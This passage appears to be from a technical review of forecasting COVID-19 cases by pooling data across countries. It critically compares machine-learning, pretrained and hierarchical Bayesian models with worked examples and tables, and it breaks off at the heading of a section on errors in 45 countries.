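*Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization* (2025) fitted a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people to the early part of a COVID-19 wave in Argentina. Argentina's data alone gave a recovery rate of zero, so nobody in the model ever stops being infectious and the wave ends only when everyone has caught the virus. Fitting one set of parameters to all 15 countries gave a transmission rate of 0.35 and a recovery rate of 0.28, so each case infects about 1.25 others at the start. A compromise that let each country's parameters differ slightly raised this to 1.5. If everyone is susceptible at first,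 the model implies that 37% of people are eventually infected at 1.25 and 59% at 1.5. Full pooling avoided the absurd recovery rate of zero, but the forecast still depended heavily on how much the countries' parameters could differ.

### The Cyprus experiment

Komodromos and colleagues compared pooled and separate models on the same forecasts. They took daily confirmed cases from 2020 to 2022 for 46 countries in and around Europe from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of cases and policies. For Cyprus they used the health ministry's weekly reports, which were more consistent. When a country skipped days of reporting, they spread the next reported total evenly over the gap. They excluded countries missing more than a ninth of reporting days.

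Each model was trained on four sets of countries: Cyprus alone, countries whose cases correlated with those of Cyprus, countries whose cases did not, and all the countries together. A country counted as correlated if its rank correlation with Cyprus was above 0.3 or below −0.3. Between October 2020 and June 2022, Greece had the highest correlation with Cyprus, at 0.68, and Albania the lowest, at −0.15.

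There were three test periods. The large-wave test covered 182 days, from midway through Cyprus's biggest wave in early 2022 to the end of the next one. The calm test contained no wave days, and the models trained for it had only three smaller waves from Cyprus to learn from. The late test covered the final part of the series.

The two machine-learning models were XGBoost and a Transformer. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A Transformer is a neural network that relates every day in the input window to every other day. Komodromos and colleagues trained each model 15 times and averaged the errors. The baselines were an ARIMA model and simple rules such as repeating the last value. The table gives errors for forecasts one to seven days ahead, with a 14-day window for the machine-learning models.

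| Model | Large wave: absolute error (cases a day) | Large wave: percentage error | Calm: percentage error | Late: percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 445 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 39.3 |
| Last week's average | 492 | 35.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| ARIMA | 435 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| XGBoost, Cyprus only | 461 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| XGBoost, all countries | 361 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
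| Transformer, Cyprus only | 487 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Transformer, all countries | 370 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

Pooling reduced the absolute error of both models by 22% to 31% in all three tests, and the pooled models beat every baseline. In the large-wave test, both models trained on Cyprus alone had a higher absolute error than ARIMA, at 461 and 487 cases a day against 435, although XGBoost had a lower percentage error. In the calm and late tests, last week's average had a lower percentage error than either Cyprus-only model. These results give little reason to use machine learning on Cypriot data alone.

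In the large-wave test, XGBoost had an error of 352 when it trained on correlated countries, 361 on all countries and 423 on uncorrelated ones, compared with 461 on Cyprus alone. The Transformer's errors, in the same order, were 408, 370, 372 and 487. Even the uncorrelated countries, whose waves came at different times from those of Cyprus, therefore improved the forecasts. Correlation compares cases on the same dates, so it misses waves of similar shape that come a month apart, but a pooled model can learn from them. So the gain from pooling seems to come mostly from having more examples of growth and decline, as the theory predicts.

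Similarity between countries probably still had some effect. On wave days, adding correlated countries to the training data reduced XGBoost's error from 688 to 492, while adding uncorrelated ones reduced it only to 623. However, the correlated group may have been larger. It also had a small unfair advantage if Komodromos and colleagues formed the groups using the published correlations, which cover some of the test period. The Transformer did better with uncorrelated countries, but this is only weak evidence against an effect of similarity, because its error with the correlated group had a standard deviation of 156 over the 15 runs.

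In this test, pooling improved XGBoost's forecasts only during the waves. On the other 75 days, the version trained on all countries had a slightly higher error than the national one, 146 against 137. In the calm test, where the national model had less history to learn from, pooling reduced the error from 53 to 40.

The 14-day window makes pooling look better than it should. Komodromos and colleagues chose it because it gave the lowest errors for models trained on all countries, but national XGBoost did better with seven days, with an absolute error of 431 cases against 461. If each version uses its best window, the gain from pooling falls from 22% to 16%, and the national model roughly equals ARIMA. If both use seven days, the pooled version has a slightly lower absolute error (406 cases) but a higher percentage error (28.3% against 27.5%). They also compared windows on the same 182 days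 they used for the large-wave results, which makes the chosen window look slightly better than it is. Still, Montero-Manso and Hyndman would expect a pooled model to benefit from a longer window.

The main limitation is that the experiment forecast infections only for Cyprus, a small country with a noisy series, where pooling should help most. It did not test how much Germany would gain. The forecasts were single numbers without intervals. Reported totals were also spread backwards over missing days, so some windows included information that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

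### Pooled neural networks for the G7

Larger countries also appear to benefit from pooling. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Estimation in Panel Data Models*, forecast new cases per 100,000 people in the G7 countries. The inputs were cases and seven related series, including deaths, tests and vaccinations, each at lags of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. The researchers refitted the models every week and tested them from 6 February 2021 to 24 December 2022.

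They compared four models. The first was a pooled network with the same parameters for all seven countries. The second combined the pooled network with a small network for each country, trained on the pooled network's errors. The third was a separate network for each country, and the fourth was a linear panel model in which each country's equation includes every other country's past values. The table shows root mean squared errors averaged over the seven countries, on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 is the highest.

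| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | 21 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Pooled network plus country networks | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Separate networks | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| Linear panel | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The pooled network had the lowest error in every country at every horizon. Adding country networks made it worse, apparently because they overfitted.

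Pooling alone cannot explain a three- to fourfold improvement, because the comparison models were weak. Forecasts normally get worse further ahead, but the errors of the separate networks and the linear panel fell as the horizon grew, so these models can have learned little from recent data. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so an error of 0.33 may be worse than forecasting the same middle value every day. The linear panel has 7 countries × 8 variables × 28 lags = 1,568 coefficients in each equation, more than the number of days in the data. Chronopoulos and colleagues did not report a simple baseline, such as repeating the last observed value.

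The study also found an advantage for pooling that does not depend on such large gaps. When Chronopoulos and colleagues added nine measures of government restrictions, such as school closures, the pooled network's seven-day error fell in all seven countries, by 6% to 17%, while the separate networks got worse in four. A single country changes its policies only a few times, often several at once, so it is hard to tell from its data alone what each policy does. Pooling seven countries gives the network more combinations of policies to learn from.

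### Pretrained models

Pretrained models take pooling furthest. Developers train one large model on series from many fields, such as electricity demand, retail sales and weather. Others then apply it to a new series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The model receives only the target country's recent history as input. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) counts 22 such models at leading venues within a few years.

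*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test on epidemic data so far, compared 15 models on 40 data sets. Of these, 21 were for COVID-19, including daily cases in 30 European countries from January 2020 to October 2022. Two pretrained models, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, had the lowest errors overall. TimesFM ranked best at the longest horizons (30 days for daily data), with an average rank of 2.21 out of 15, and Chronos-2 ranked best at the shorter ones. Their lead over XGBoost and other conventional methods was small at short horizons. It was less consistent on short series with many zeros, where conventional methods sometimes did better.

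The other models ran on default settings, with 24 observations as input, and Panja and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could improve them. Their only statistical baseline was repeating the last value, and they did not test prediction intervals. Performance also varies between pretrained models and between data sets. *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports errors on COVID-19 deaths of about 0.04 for two versions of a model called Moirai and 0.204 for TimesFM, about five times as high.

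A more serious problem is information leakage, where the training data contain information about the test outcomes. The COVID-19 series in these tests date from 2020 to 2024 and have long been public, so a developer's training collection may include them. Removing the exact series isn't enough, because a model trained on the Omicron wave in Denmark or in hospital admissions can pick up the rough shape of the same wave in Austria, which no forecaster knew in December 2021. Tests on old COVID-19 data may therefore overstate how well such models would forecast a new epidemic.

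Simulated training data reduce this risk. They also get around the shortage of real waves, because developers can generate as many as they want. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model trained entirely on simulated outbreaks. It reports that the model had a lower mean absolute error on forecasts from early in the pandemic than every model in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and ranked in the top two for the other diseases tested. The comparison with teams forecasting in 2020 is not entirely fair, because the developers chose the range of simulated epidemics after seeing how COVID-19 behaved. *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated data, reports that public health agencies in several countries now use the model.

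More pretraining data also seem to help. In *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025), a model pretrained on epidemic series became more accurate as the researchers added more series. But the kind of data matters. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* tested a language model on case and death counts. Without further training, its median percentage error was about 9 × 10¹⁴. After training on past counts, it was competitive with classical methods, but it significantly outperformed only XGBoost.

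*Chronos-2* (2026) compares the model of that name, on influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections, with the combined forecast of Europe's RespiCast hub, which draws on many different models. Without any training on the task, Chronos-2 was competitive at short horizons and better at longer ones, especially for acute respiratory infections. This is evidence for pooling across diseases, though both illnesses return every winter and are easier to anticipate than a new virus.

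### Large countries and uneven reporting

A pooled model can be accurate on average and poor for small countries. Retail data show the same pattern. Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024), in *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, forecast the sales of each of 3,049 Walmart products in total, by state and by store, and measured error relative to a naive forecast on past data. On the large national totals, one model for all products had an error of 0.77, compared with 1.33 for separate models. On the small store-level series, its error was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the separate models. Zhao and Abolghasemi suggest that the pooled model was more sensitive to large values.

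Putting countries on a common scale reduces the dominance of those with large case counts but removes information about the level of infection. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that rescaling each series reduced the relative error of a pooled network by about 5% but increased the absolute error by 2%. Adding each series' original scale as an extra input kept the improvement in relative error and removed the increase in absolute error. For epidemics, the natural extra input is cases per 100,000 people, because a country where many people have recently been infected has fewer left to infect.

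That figure is comparable across countries only if they detected similar shares of their infections, and estimates by Barber and colleagues suggest they did not. A pooled model that associates a certain level of reported cases with the end of a wave in one country may predict a peak far too early or too late in another.

Reporting days differ between countries, so a dip in daily counts that is routine in one country could mean falling infections in another. A 14-day window contains two weekly cycles, which makes a routine dip easier to recognise. This may be one reason the pooled models for Cyprus did better with 14 days than with seven. Spreading weekly totals evenly over days produces seven identical values followed by a jump, and with too many such countries the model would learn that tomorrow's count usually equals today's. Training on weekly totals avoids both problems but leaves a seventh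 as many rows.

### Identifiers, clusters and local fine-tuning

One remedy is to add a country identifier to each row of data. In a linear model, the identifier can give every country its own constant *a* while all share the multiple *b*. If it also changes *b*, every country has its own parameters and the model is equivalent to separate country models, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out. Neural networks usually represent each country by a few learned numbers, which limits how much the model can vary between countries.

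A model can use measured characteristics, but not a country identifier, to forecast for a country that was not in its training data. In *Variational-LSTM autoencoder to forecast the spread of coronavirus across the globe*, Ibrahim, Haworth and colleagues (2021) trained one network for all countries, with population density, the urban share of the population and the fertility rate among its inputs. They tested it on only the last six days of data, too short a period to show whether these inputs helped.

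Another remedy is to group similar countries and fit one model per group. This lies between separate and pooled models, and the sum of logarithms in the error bound has one term per group instead of one per country. On 100,000 series recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly, Montero-Manso and Hyndman reduced a pooled network's error from 0.815 to 0.763 by grouping series with the same interval. Giving one network the interval and other features of each series as inputs did about as well, at 0.760. In another experiment, they split monthly series into ten groups at random, fitted a linear rule to each, and still improved the forecasts. Some of the benefit of clustering therefore comes from having more parameters, whether or not the groups make sense.

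Clusters based on case counts can also overfit, because the forecaster chooses them from the same short series used to train the model. In the Cyprus results, selecting correlated countries gave XGBoost only a marginally lower absolute error than using all 46, and gave the Transformer a higher one. Grouping countries by how they report, for instance daily or weekly, is probably safer because it does not depend on the course of the epidemic.

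Local fine-tuning takes a pooled model and trains it a little further on the target country's data. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) tested this in US states on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of winter lung infections. The researchers trained a network on seven states with different climates and populations, then fine-tuned it on each of the others. Pooled training predicted the timing of the season better than training on one state, and brief fine-tuning could replace a longer local record. The virus returns every year, so the states share a seasonal pattern that countries did not have in the first year of COVID-19.

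Fine-tuning is a rough form of partial pooling, because a few training steps leave the parameters close to their pooled values. The number of steps determines how far a country's parameters can move from those values, and choosing it requires held-out local data, which are scarce in the countries that need pooling most. Too much local freedom can make forecasts worse. The country-specific parts of the G7 networks raised the error in all seven countries, even though each had at least ten months of daily data.

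## Country models that share a common distribution

In fine-tuning, the forecaster chooses how far a country's parameters may move from the pooled ones. Partial pooling uses the data to estimate that distance. It treats the countries' parameters as draws from a single distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from all countries at once. The distribution is narrow when countries are alike, which keeps each country's parameters close to the average, and wide when they differ a lot, so that each country's parameters depend mostly on its own data. Statisticians call such models hierarchical or multilevel.

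### How much weight a country's own data get

The simple case from the earlier sections is enough to derive the size of the pull. Let *m* be the average weekly growth observed in one country over *n* weeks, and *μ* the average over all countries. Partial pooling estimates the country's true average growth as

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *μ*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The country's own average misses the truth with variance *s*² = 0.3²/*n*, the estimation variance. The average over all countries misses it with variance *τ*² = 0.1², the variance between countries. These two misses are independent, so the expected squared error of the combination is *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*τ*². It is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means *ws*² = (1 − *w*)*τ*², and therefore

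*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

With four weeks of data, *s*² is 0.0225 and *τ*² is 0.01, so the country's own average gets a weight *w* of 0.31. If cases there grew by 0.25 a week and the average over all countries is 0.05, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.20 = 0.11. The remaining squared error is *τ*²(1 − *w*), which gives a typical error of 0.083, lower than that of either the separate or the pooled estimate.

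| Weeks of data | Weight on own data | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 52 | 0.85 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.038 |

Over a four-week forecast, an error of 0.083 a week becomes a factor of about 1.39 in infections, compared with 1.82 for the separate model and 1.49 for the pooled one. With 16 weeks of data the factor is 1.27, compared with 1.35 for the separate model. The weight on the country's own data is *n*/(*n* + 9), so the other countries add as much information as nine extra weeks of that data. With a year of data, the separate model is nearly as accurate.

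The forecast itself improves less, because random scatter over the coming four weeks still adds an error of 0.6. With four weeks of data, the total error on the logarithmic scale is 0.85 for the separate model, 0.72 for the pooled model and 0.69 for partial pooling. Partial pooling's error is 19% lower than the separate model's but only 5% lower than the pooled model's.

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows *μ* and *τ*. In practice the model has to estimate both, and *τ* is harder to estimate. With four weeks of data per country, the observed averages vary with a variance of about 0.0325, of which 0.0225 is noise and only 0.01 reflects real differences between countries. With 32 independent countries, the standard error of that total is about 0.008, so the estimate of *τ*² could easily be 0.002 or 0.018, which would make the weight on a country's own data 0.08 or 0.44. With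 seven countries, the standard error is 0.019, nearly twice *τ*² itself. Full pooling may be safer for such a small group, as the results for the G7 networks suggest.

Most hierarchical models of COVID-19 use Bayesian methods to handle uncertainty about the spread of the shared distribution. The forecaster chooses a loose prior, which is an initial belief about the distribution's centre and spread, and a simulation then produces many sets of values that are compatible with the data. Some sets have a narrow distribution, which pulls country estimates strongly towards the centre, and others have a wide one, which pulls them weakly. Forecasting from all the sets makes the intervals reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about how much countries differ.

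### A test against separate growth curves

At least one study has directly tested on COVID-19 whether partial pooling beats separate models. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted Richards growth curves to cumulative cases in 40 countries from 22 January to 14 May 2020. They compared separate curves, curves whose parameters share a common distribution, and curves for which the centre of that distribution also depends on each country's characteristics. They held out the last two to 28 days of the series for testing. Both hierarchical versions had a lower mean squared error than the separate curves over every test period, and the gap tended to widen over longer periods. Including country characteristics barely improved accuracy.

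Lee and colleagues liken this to a well-known result on baseball. Pulling each player's early-season batting average towards the group average gives better predictions for the rest of the season than using the player's own average alone. This method, the James–Stein estimator, lowers the expected total squared error over all players but does not guarantee a better prediction for each one. Similarly, sharing information between countries does not guarantee a better forecast for each country.

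This is hard to check because their error measure averages squared errors in raw cumulative cases, so the largest outbreaks dominate it. On 14 May the United States had 5.6 times as many cases as Russia, the country with the second most, so the same percentage error counts about 32 times as much for the United States. The hierarchical curves may have had a lower average error mainly because they forecast a few large countries better, although those countries have the most informative counts.

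Sharing information across countries also could not overcome the limits of the growth curve. The hierarchical model predicted a final size of 1,760,569 cases for the American epidemic, but the country had passed 3.5 million by mid-July. The model used a Richards curve, which allows only one wave, for every country in the data set.

*A Hierarchical Model for Estimating HIV Epidemics* (2014) made a broader comparison, over a much longer epidemic. It tested independent models against a hierarchical one on 38 data sets from 19 countries. The hierarchical model fitted better in 33 of them, as measured by expected log-likelihood. It was better by more than five points in 25 data sets and worse by that much in only one. Its estimates for different areas also rise and fall together, which affects the uncertainty of totals because errors partly cancel only when they are independent.

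### The panel model of Liu, Moon and Schorfheide

Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Panel Forecasts of Country-Level Covid-19 Infections*, produced the most fully documented hierarchical forecasts of the first wave and updated them weekly. They forecast active infections, meaning confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths, after smoothing the counts over three days. They measured time in each country from the day it reached 100 confirmed cases. This aligned countries by stage of outbreak, so the forecasts for countries hit later could use data from countries hit earlier.

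The model describes the daily growth rate *y* of active infections in country *i* as a straight line in time, with a break at the peak, plus persistent shocks:

*y*ᵢₜ = *γ*₀ᵢ + *γ*₁ᵢ*t* + (*δ*₀ᵢ + *δ*₁ᵢ*t*) × [1 after the peak, 0 before] + *u*ᵢₜ, with *u*ᵢₜ = *ρu*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

The slope *γ*₁ is negative, so growth slows every day until it reaches zero on day −*γ*₀/*γ*₁, when infections peak. After the peak, the *δ* terms make the slope shallower, because in standard epidemic models infections fall more slowly than they rose. The shocks *u* carry over from day to day with strength *ρ*, so unusually fast growth in one week tends to continue into the next.

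A small change in the slope of the growth rate can change the forecast greatly. Suppose an outbreak starts with a growth rate of 0.2 a day and a slope of −0.02. Growth reaches zero after ten days, when infections have multiplied by e^(0.2²/(2 × 0.02)) = e, or about 2.7. With a slope of −0.005, the peak comes after 40 days and infections have multiplied by e⁴, or about 55.

Each country has its own four trend coefficients and its own shock variance. The coefficients come from a common normal distribution, truncated so that their signs make sense, and the shock variances come from another common distribution. Only *ρ* is the same for every country, so the model mixes partial and full pooling.

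The estimation algorithm draws plausible coefficients for each country given the current common distribution, then draws a new common distribution given those coefficients, and repeats both steps many times. If a country's infections are still at their maximum on the last day of data, the algorithm treats the peak as still to come. Such a country has no data on its decline, so its *δ* coefficients come from the common distribution alone.

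To forecast, Liu and colleagues take one set of drawn parameters, draw random future shocks, and add up the resulting growth rates from the last observed level. They repeat this for every set of parameters. The middle 80% of the simulated paths forms the 80% interval, which covers uncertainty about both the parameters and the future shocks. For Germany in mid-April, including the shocks made the intervals about 50% wider. For infection levels, the upper end of the interval lies much further from the median than the lower end, because a few days of renewed growth multiply infections.

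Liu and colleagues started with 185 locations and kept 110. They dropped places with fewer than 100 active infections, places with too few observations, and places where growth had been rising over time, since the model requires growth to fall. This last rule removed outbreaks that were still accelerating, so they estimated the common distribution only from places where the epidemic was already slowing.

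### When every country is wrong in the same direction

The forecasts made on 4 April 2020 failed badly, but those made a week later did much better. The table shows the share of outcomes up to 2 May that fell inside the 80% intervals.

| Forecast date | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April | 47% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 11 April | 82% | 69% | 50% | – |
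| 18 April | 83% | 69% | – | – |
| 25 April | 85% | – | – | – |

If the intervals had been right and countries had erred independently, about 72% to 88% of the 110 outcomes would have fallen inside them. Only 2% did, or about two countries, so independent chance errors do not explain the other 108 misses.

On 4 April only seven of the 110 locations had passed their peak. Forecasts of the decline in the others depended almost entirely on those seven, which were not a random sample because their outbreaks had turned early. The estimated slope was also far too steep. The typical *γ*₁ was about −0.032 on 4 April and about −0.005 two weeks later, when 36 locations had passed their peak. In the example above, with initial growth of 0.2, the peak comes after six days with the first value and after 40 with the second. Growth rates had dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight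 line fitted to the early drop reached zero much too soon.

Liu and colleagues report that the largest remaining errors in the 18 April forecasts were for countries where infections had not yet peaked, such as Afghanistan and Algeria. The model forecast a downturn in these countries within two weeks, but infections kept climbing.

Partial pooling does not protect against this kind of error, because it pulls every country's estimate towards the same centre. If the estimate of that centre is wrong by an amount *b*, each country's estimate is wrong by (1 − *w*)*b* in the same direction, and averaging over more countries does not help. In the simple case with four weeks of data, a centre that is 0.1 a week too low makes every country's estimate about 0.07 a week too low. After four weeks, every forecast is too low by a factor of 1.32. The error is largest for the countries with the least data,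 which partial pooling is meant to help.

The model also makes its intervals too narrow by drawing each country's shocks independently, which leaves out events that raise growth everywhere at once. A forecaster can add a shock common to all countries, but its size is hard to estimate from data that cover a single wave.

The sharing was probably not the only cause of the forecast errors. A separate model with the same straight-line trend would also have extrapolated the early slowdown, and for a country before its peak it would have had no data on the decline. The working paper does not compare the panel with separate models, so we cannot tell from its coverage figures how much pooling helped or hurt. The journal version, *Panel forecasts of country-level Covid-19 infections* (Liu, Moon and Schorfheide, 2021), reports "some evidence" that early outbreaks can sharpen forecasts for late locations,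 which is a narrower claim than that the panel beats country-by-country forecasting in general. It also reports that uncertainty is greatest before and around the peak.

Both versions describe coverage one week ahead as close to the intended level, which is true of the wide intervals but not the 50% intervals. The 50% intervals issued on 18 April contained only 36% of outcomes after one week and 28% after two, so the middle of the forecast was still in the wrong place for many countries, and the wide tails compensated for this error.

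### A hierarchical logistic model for 251 regions

Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, tested partial pooling on more places, with less data for each. The model fits a five-parameter logistic curve to cumulative cases in 251 countries and administrative regions, and the parameters follow normal distributions across regions. Kriston fitted it to data up to 29 March 2020, when half of the regions had 25 days of data or fewer and half had reported no more than 139 cases. Kriston compared the forecasts with the counts two weeks, one month and two months later.

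Forecasts were reasonably accurate for the typical region, with a median error below 20% at every horizon, but errors varied widely across regions. After two weeks, forecasts for 20% of regions were too high or too low by more than a factor of three. This share rose to 39% after one month and 48% after two months. The root mean squared error on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 2.5 after two weeks and 7.1 after two months.

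Kriston calls the two-week accuracy very high, mainly because the forecasts explain 98% of the variation in the logarithm of cases. But counts on the day of the forecast ranged from 1 to 140,886, so almost any method that puts large outbreaks above small ones would score well on that measure. The study also has no baseline that repeats the last value or growth rate. For the typical region, the fitted curve was about a third too low on 29 March, even though that day's count was already in the data. Starting from the last observed count, as Liu and colleagues do, removes that part of the error. So does giving each country an autoregressive component that follows its recent level, as the hierarchical model of daily counts in *Global Short-Term Forecasting of Covid-19 Cases* (2020) does.

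The worst forecasts were far too low. Among regions that had at least 10,000 cases after two months, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 440 for Bangladesh, 110 for Belarus, 100 for Qatar and nearly 50 for India. The largest overestimates were by a factor of four for Austria and nearly three for Switzerland. Selecting regions by their later case count exaggerates this imbalance because it favours those where the epidemic grew more than expected. Still, the pattern is consistent with shrinkage toward the average. Kriston notes that the model assumes control measures of similar timing and strength everywhere, but Austria and Switzerland brought the first wave down unusually fast, while Bangladesh, India and Qatar were still seeing steady growth in June.

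The centre of the distribution was about right in these forecasts, and the misses were for countries far from it, whereas in the 4 April panel forecasts the centre was wrong and the forecasts for nearly every country missed at once. Errors were also smaller in regions with longer records and more growth before the forecast date, as one would expect from the weight formula.

### Choosing the common distribution

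A forecaster first has to decide which parameters countries share. In *Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19* (2020), the modeller specifies which parameters are shared and which are unique to each country, then compares versions of the model and drops parameters that the data do not support. Properties of the virus, such as the time between infections, are natural candidates for full pooling, while contact rates and testing are specific to each country.

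The scale on which the parameters are modelled also matters. Lee and colleagues use a normal distribution for the final number of cases, but their estimates run from under 10,000 to 1.76 million. A symmetric distribution wide enough to include the United States barely constrains the estimate for Malaysia, and it allows negative case counts. In a model of American states, *How To Go Viral* (Ho, Lubik and Matthes, 2020) avoids these problems by applying the normal distribution to the logarithms of positive parameters and to a similar transformation of parameters that must lie between 0 and 1.

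Parameters may also vary together. In Liu and colleagues' estimates, countries that took longer to peak had proportionally higher peaks. A model that includes this relationship can use information about one parameter to improve its estimate of another. But it also has more to estimate, since four parameters have four variances and six covariances, and seven countries are too few to estimate them.

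Sharing information across countries is especially useful for estimating the effects of policies, because a single country changes its policies too rarely to estimate them from its own data. The software in *epidemia* (Scott, Gandy and colleagues, 2021) lets lockdown have a different effect in each country on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, and pulls these effects towards a common value. Ho and colleagues assume that social distancing and testing have the same effect on the parameters in every state, although the starting values differ. Their forecasts of daily cases matched outcomes in May and June until the steep rise at the end of June and the start of July, and caught up by mid-July. Like the panel forecasts in April, they missed a change that happened in many places at once.

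The centre of the distribution can depend on measured country characteristics, so that each country's estimates are pulled towards those of similar countries rather than the world average. The test by Lee and colleagues suggests that this helps little with 40 countries, even with a prior designed to shrink unimportant coefficients almost to zero. Regression on early-hit countries is another way to estimate the centre.

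Outlying countries are the hardest to fit with a normal distribution. Growth in South Korea fell unusually fast at the start of the outbreak, and Liu and colleagues note that this caused a fair amount of shrinkage in their fitted line for the country. China recovered much sooner than its fitted trend implied, and in the model, favourable shocks account for the difference. Neither misfit did much visible harm to later forecasts. From 18 April to 2 May, the median forecasts for China, South Korea and Germany were very close to the actual numbers, because by then all three countries were past their peaks and had their own data on the decline.

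Partial pooling can do more harm early in an outbreak. In the simple case with four weeks of data, it has a higher typical error than the separate estimate for any country whose true growth lies more than 0.21 a week from the average, which is about 4% of countries under a normal distribution. For a country 0.3 a week from the average, the typical error is 0.21 with partial pooling and 0.15 without.

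A distribution with heavier tails reduces this problem. For example, the forecaster might assume that nine countries in ten come from the usual distribution and one in ten from a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A country whose observed growth is 0.2 above average then gets an estimate 0.07 above average, close to the 0.06 it gets under the normal distribution. A country observed at 0.6 above average is pulled toward the average much less, to 0.46 instead of 0.18. The drawback is that four unusual weeks, or a sudden expansion of testing, look exactly like growth that is truly extreme.

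Kriston suggests fitting such models to comparable regions when the aim is a forecast for a single place. That would keep the estimates for Bangladesh from being pulled towards those for Austria. But a smaller group gives a less certain estimate of how much its regions differ, and at the end of March 2020 nobody could tell from 25 days of counts which countries would be comparable.

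## Learning from countries hit earlier

Forecasters can find comparable countries by looking for those that were at the same stage some weeks earlier. Brazil confirmed its 100th COVID-19 case on 14 March 2020, fourteen days after France and twelve days after Spain. If outbreaks follow similar courses, the French counts for the two weeks before 14 March are a rough guide to Brazil's counts for the two weeks after.

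### Lining up outbreaks by stage

Forecasters who use this idea count days from a marker such as the 100th confirmed case, a scale called event time. The panel model in the previous section also uses event time, but the methods described here put the earlier countries' latest counts directly into the forecast. Only countries whose outbreaks began earlier can serve as guides, so *Country transition index based on hierarchical clustering to predict next COVID-19 waves* (2021), which counts from each country's first recorded case or death, leaves out every country hit later than the one of interest.

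Any marker based on reported cases, such as the 100th case, depends on testing. A country that detects one infection in fourteen has had 1,400 infections by its 100th reported case, while a country that detects half has had 200. If infections double every three days, the first country's outbreak is about eight days ahead of the second's when each reports its 100th case.

Stübinger and Schneider (2020), in *Epidemiology of Coronavirus COVID-19*, estimated the lag between countries without a marker. They used dynamic time warping, which matches the days of one series to the days of another, in order, so that the total difference between matched values is as small as possible. The lag is the median gap between matched days. Using data to 28 March 2020, they estimated that Italy was 31 days behind China and the United States 44 days behind. They projected other countries from China's later course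 under three scenarios. A lag of 44 days allows a long forecast, but the scenarios for total cases ranged from under 200,000 to over 800,000 in the United States and from 20,000 to 200,000 in Switzerland.

### The latecomer method

Medeiros, Street and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers*, forecast a country's cumulative cases up to 14 days ahead, using the data to choose which countries hit earlier should guide the forecast. They first published their method in April 2020 and revised it until September 2021.

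Let *y* be the logarithm of total cases in the late country and *x* the same quantity in an earlier country on the same day of event time. With a single earlier country, the model is

Δ*y*ₜ = *π*Δ*x*ₜ + *γ*(*y*ₜ₋₁ − *βx*ₜ₋₁) + *u*ₜ,

where Δ is the change since the previous day and *u* is noise. The term *π*Δ*x* carries over the earlier country's growth at the same stage. The term in brackets is the error correction. It measures how far the late country has drifted from its long-run relation with the earlier one, and a negative *γ* pulls it back.

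Suppose the long-run relation implies 50,000 cases, but the late country has reported 55,000, a gap of 0.095 on the logarithmic scale. The earlier country's total grew by 0.03 on the next day of its outbreak. With *π* = 0.8 and *γ* = −0.1, the late country's forecast growth is 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.095 = 0.0145, so the forecast is about 55,800 cases. Without the correction for the gap, it would be about 56,300.

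The forecaster repeats four steps every day:

1. Take the last 28 days and regress the late country's log total on the log totals of all candidate countries and a quadratic time trend, using LASSO (the least absolute shrinkage and selection operator).
2. Fit the equation above by least squares, with only the countries that LASSO selected.
3. Forecast one day at a time. The earlier countries have already been through these days of event time, so their actual counts go into the equation.
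4. Convert the logarithms back into cases, with a factor that corrects for the bias this introduces.

LASSO penalises the absolute size of the coefficients instead of their squares. In the earlier one-input example with a penalty of 0.25, ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by a fifth, whereas LASSO moves each one 0.125 closer to zero, so 0.8 becomes 0.675 and 0.1 becomes zero. LASSO therefore drops weak candidates, which matters when there are about a dozen candidates and only 28 days of data.

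Medeiros and colleagues also repeat the last four days in the data, the latest day most often, to give them more weight. They warn that forecasts may still get worse for a few days after a sudden change.

### Errors in 45 countries

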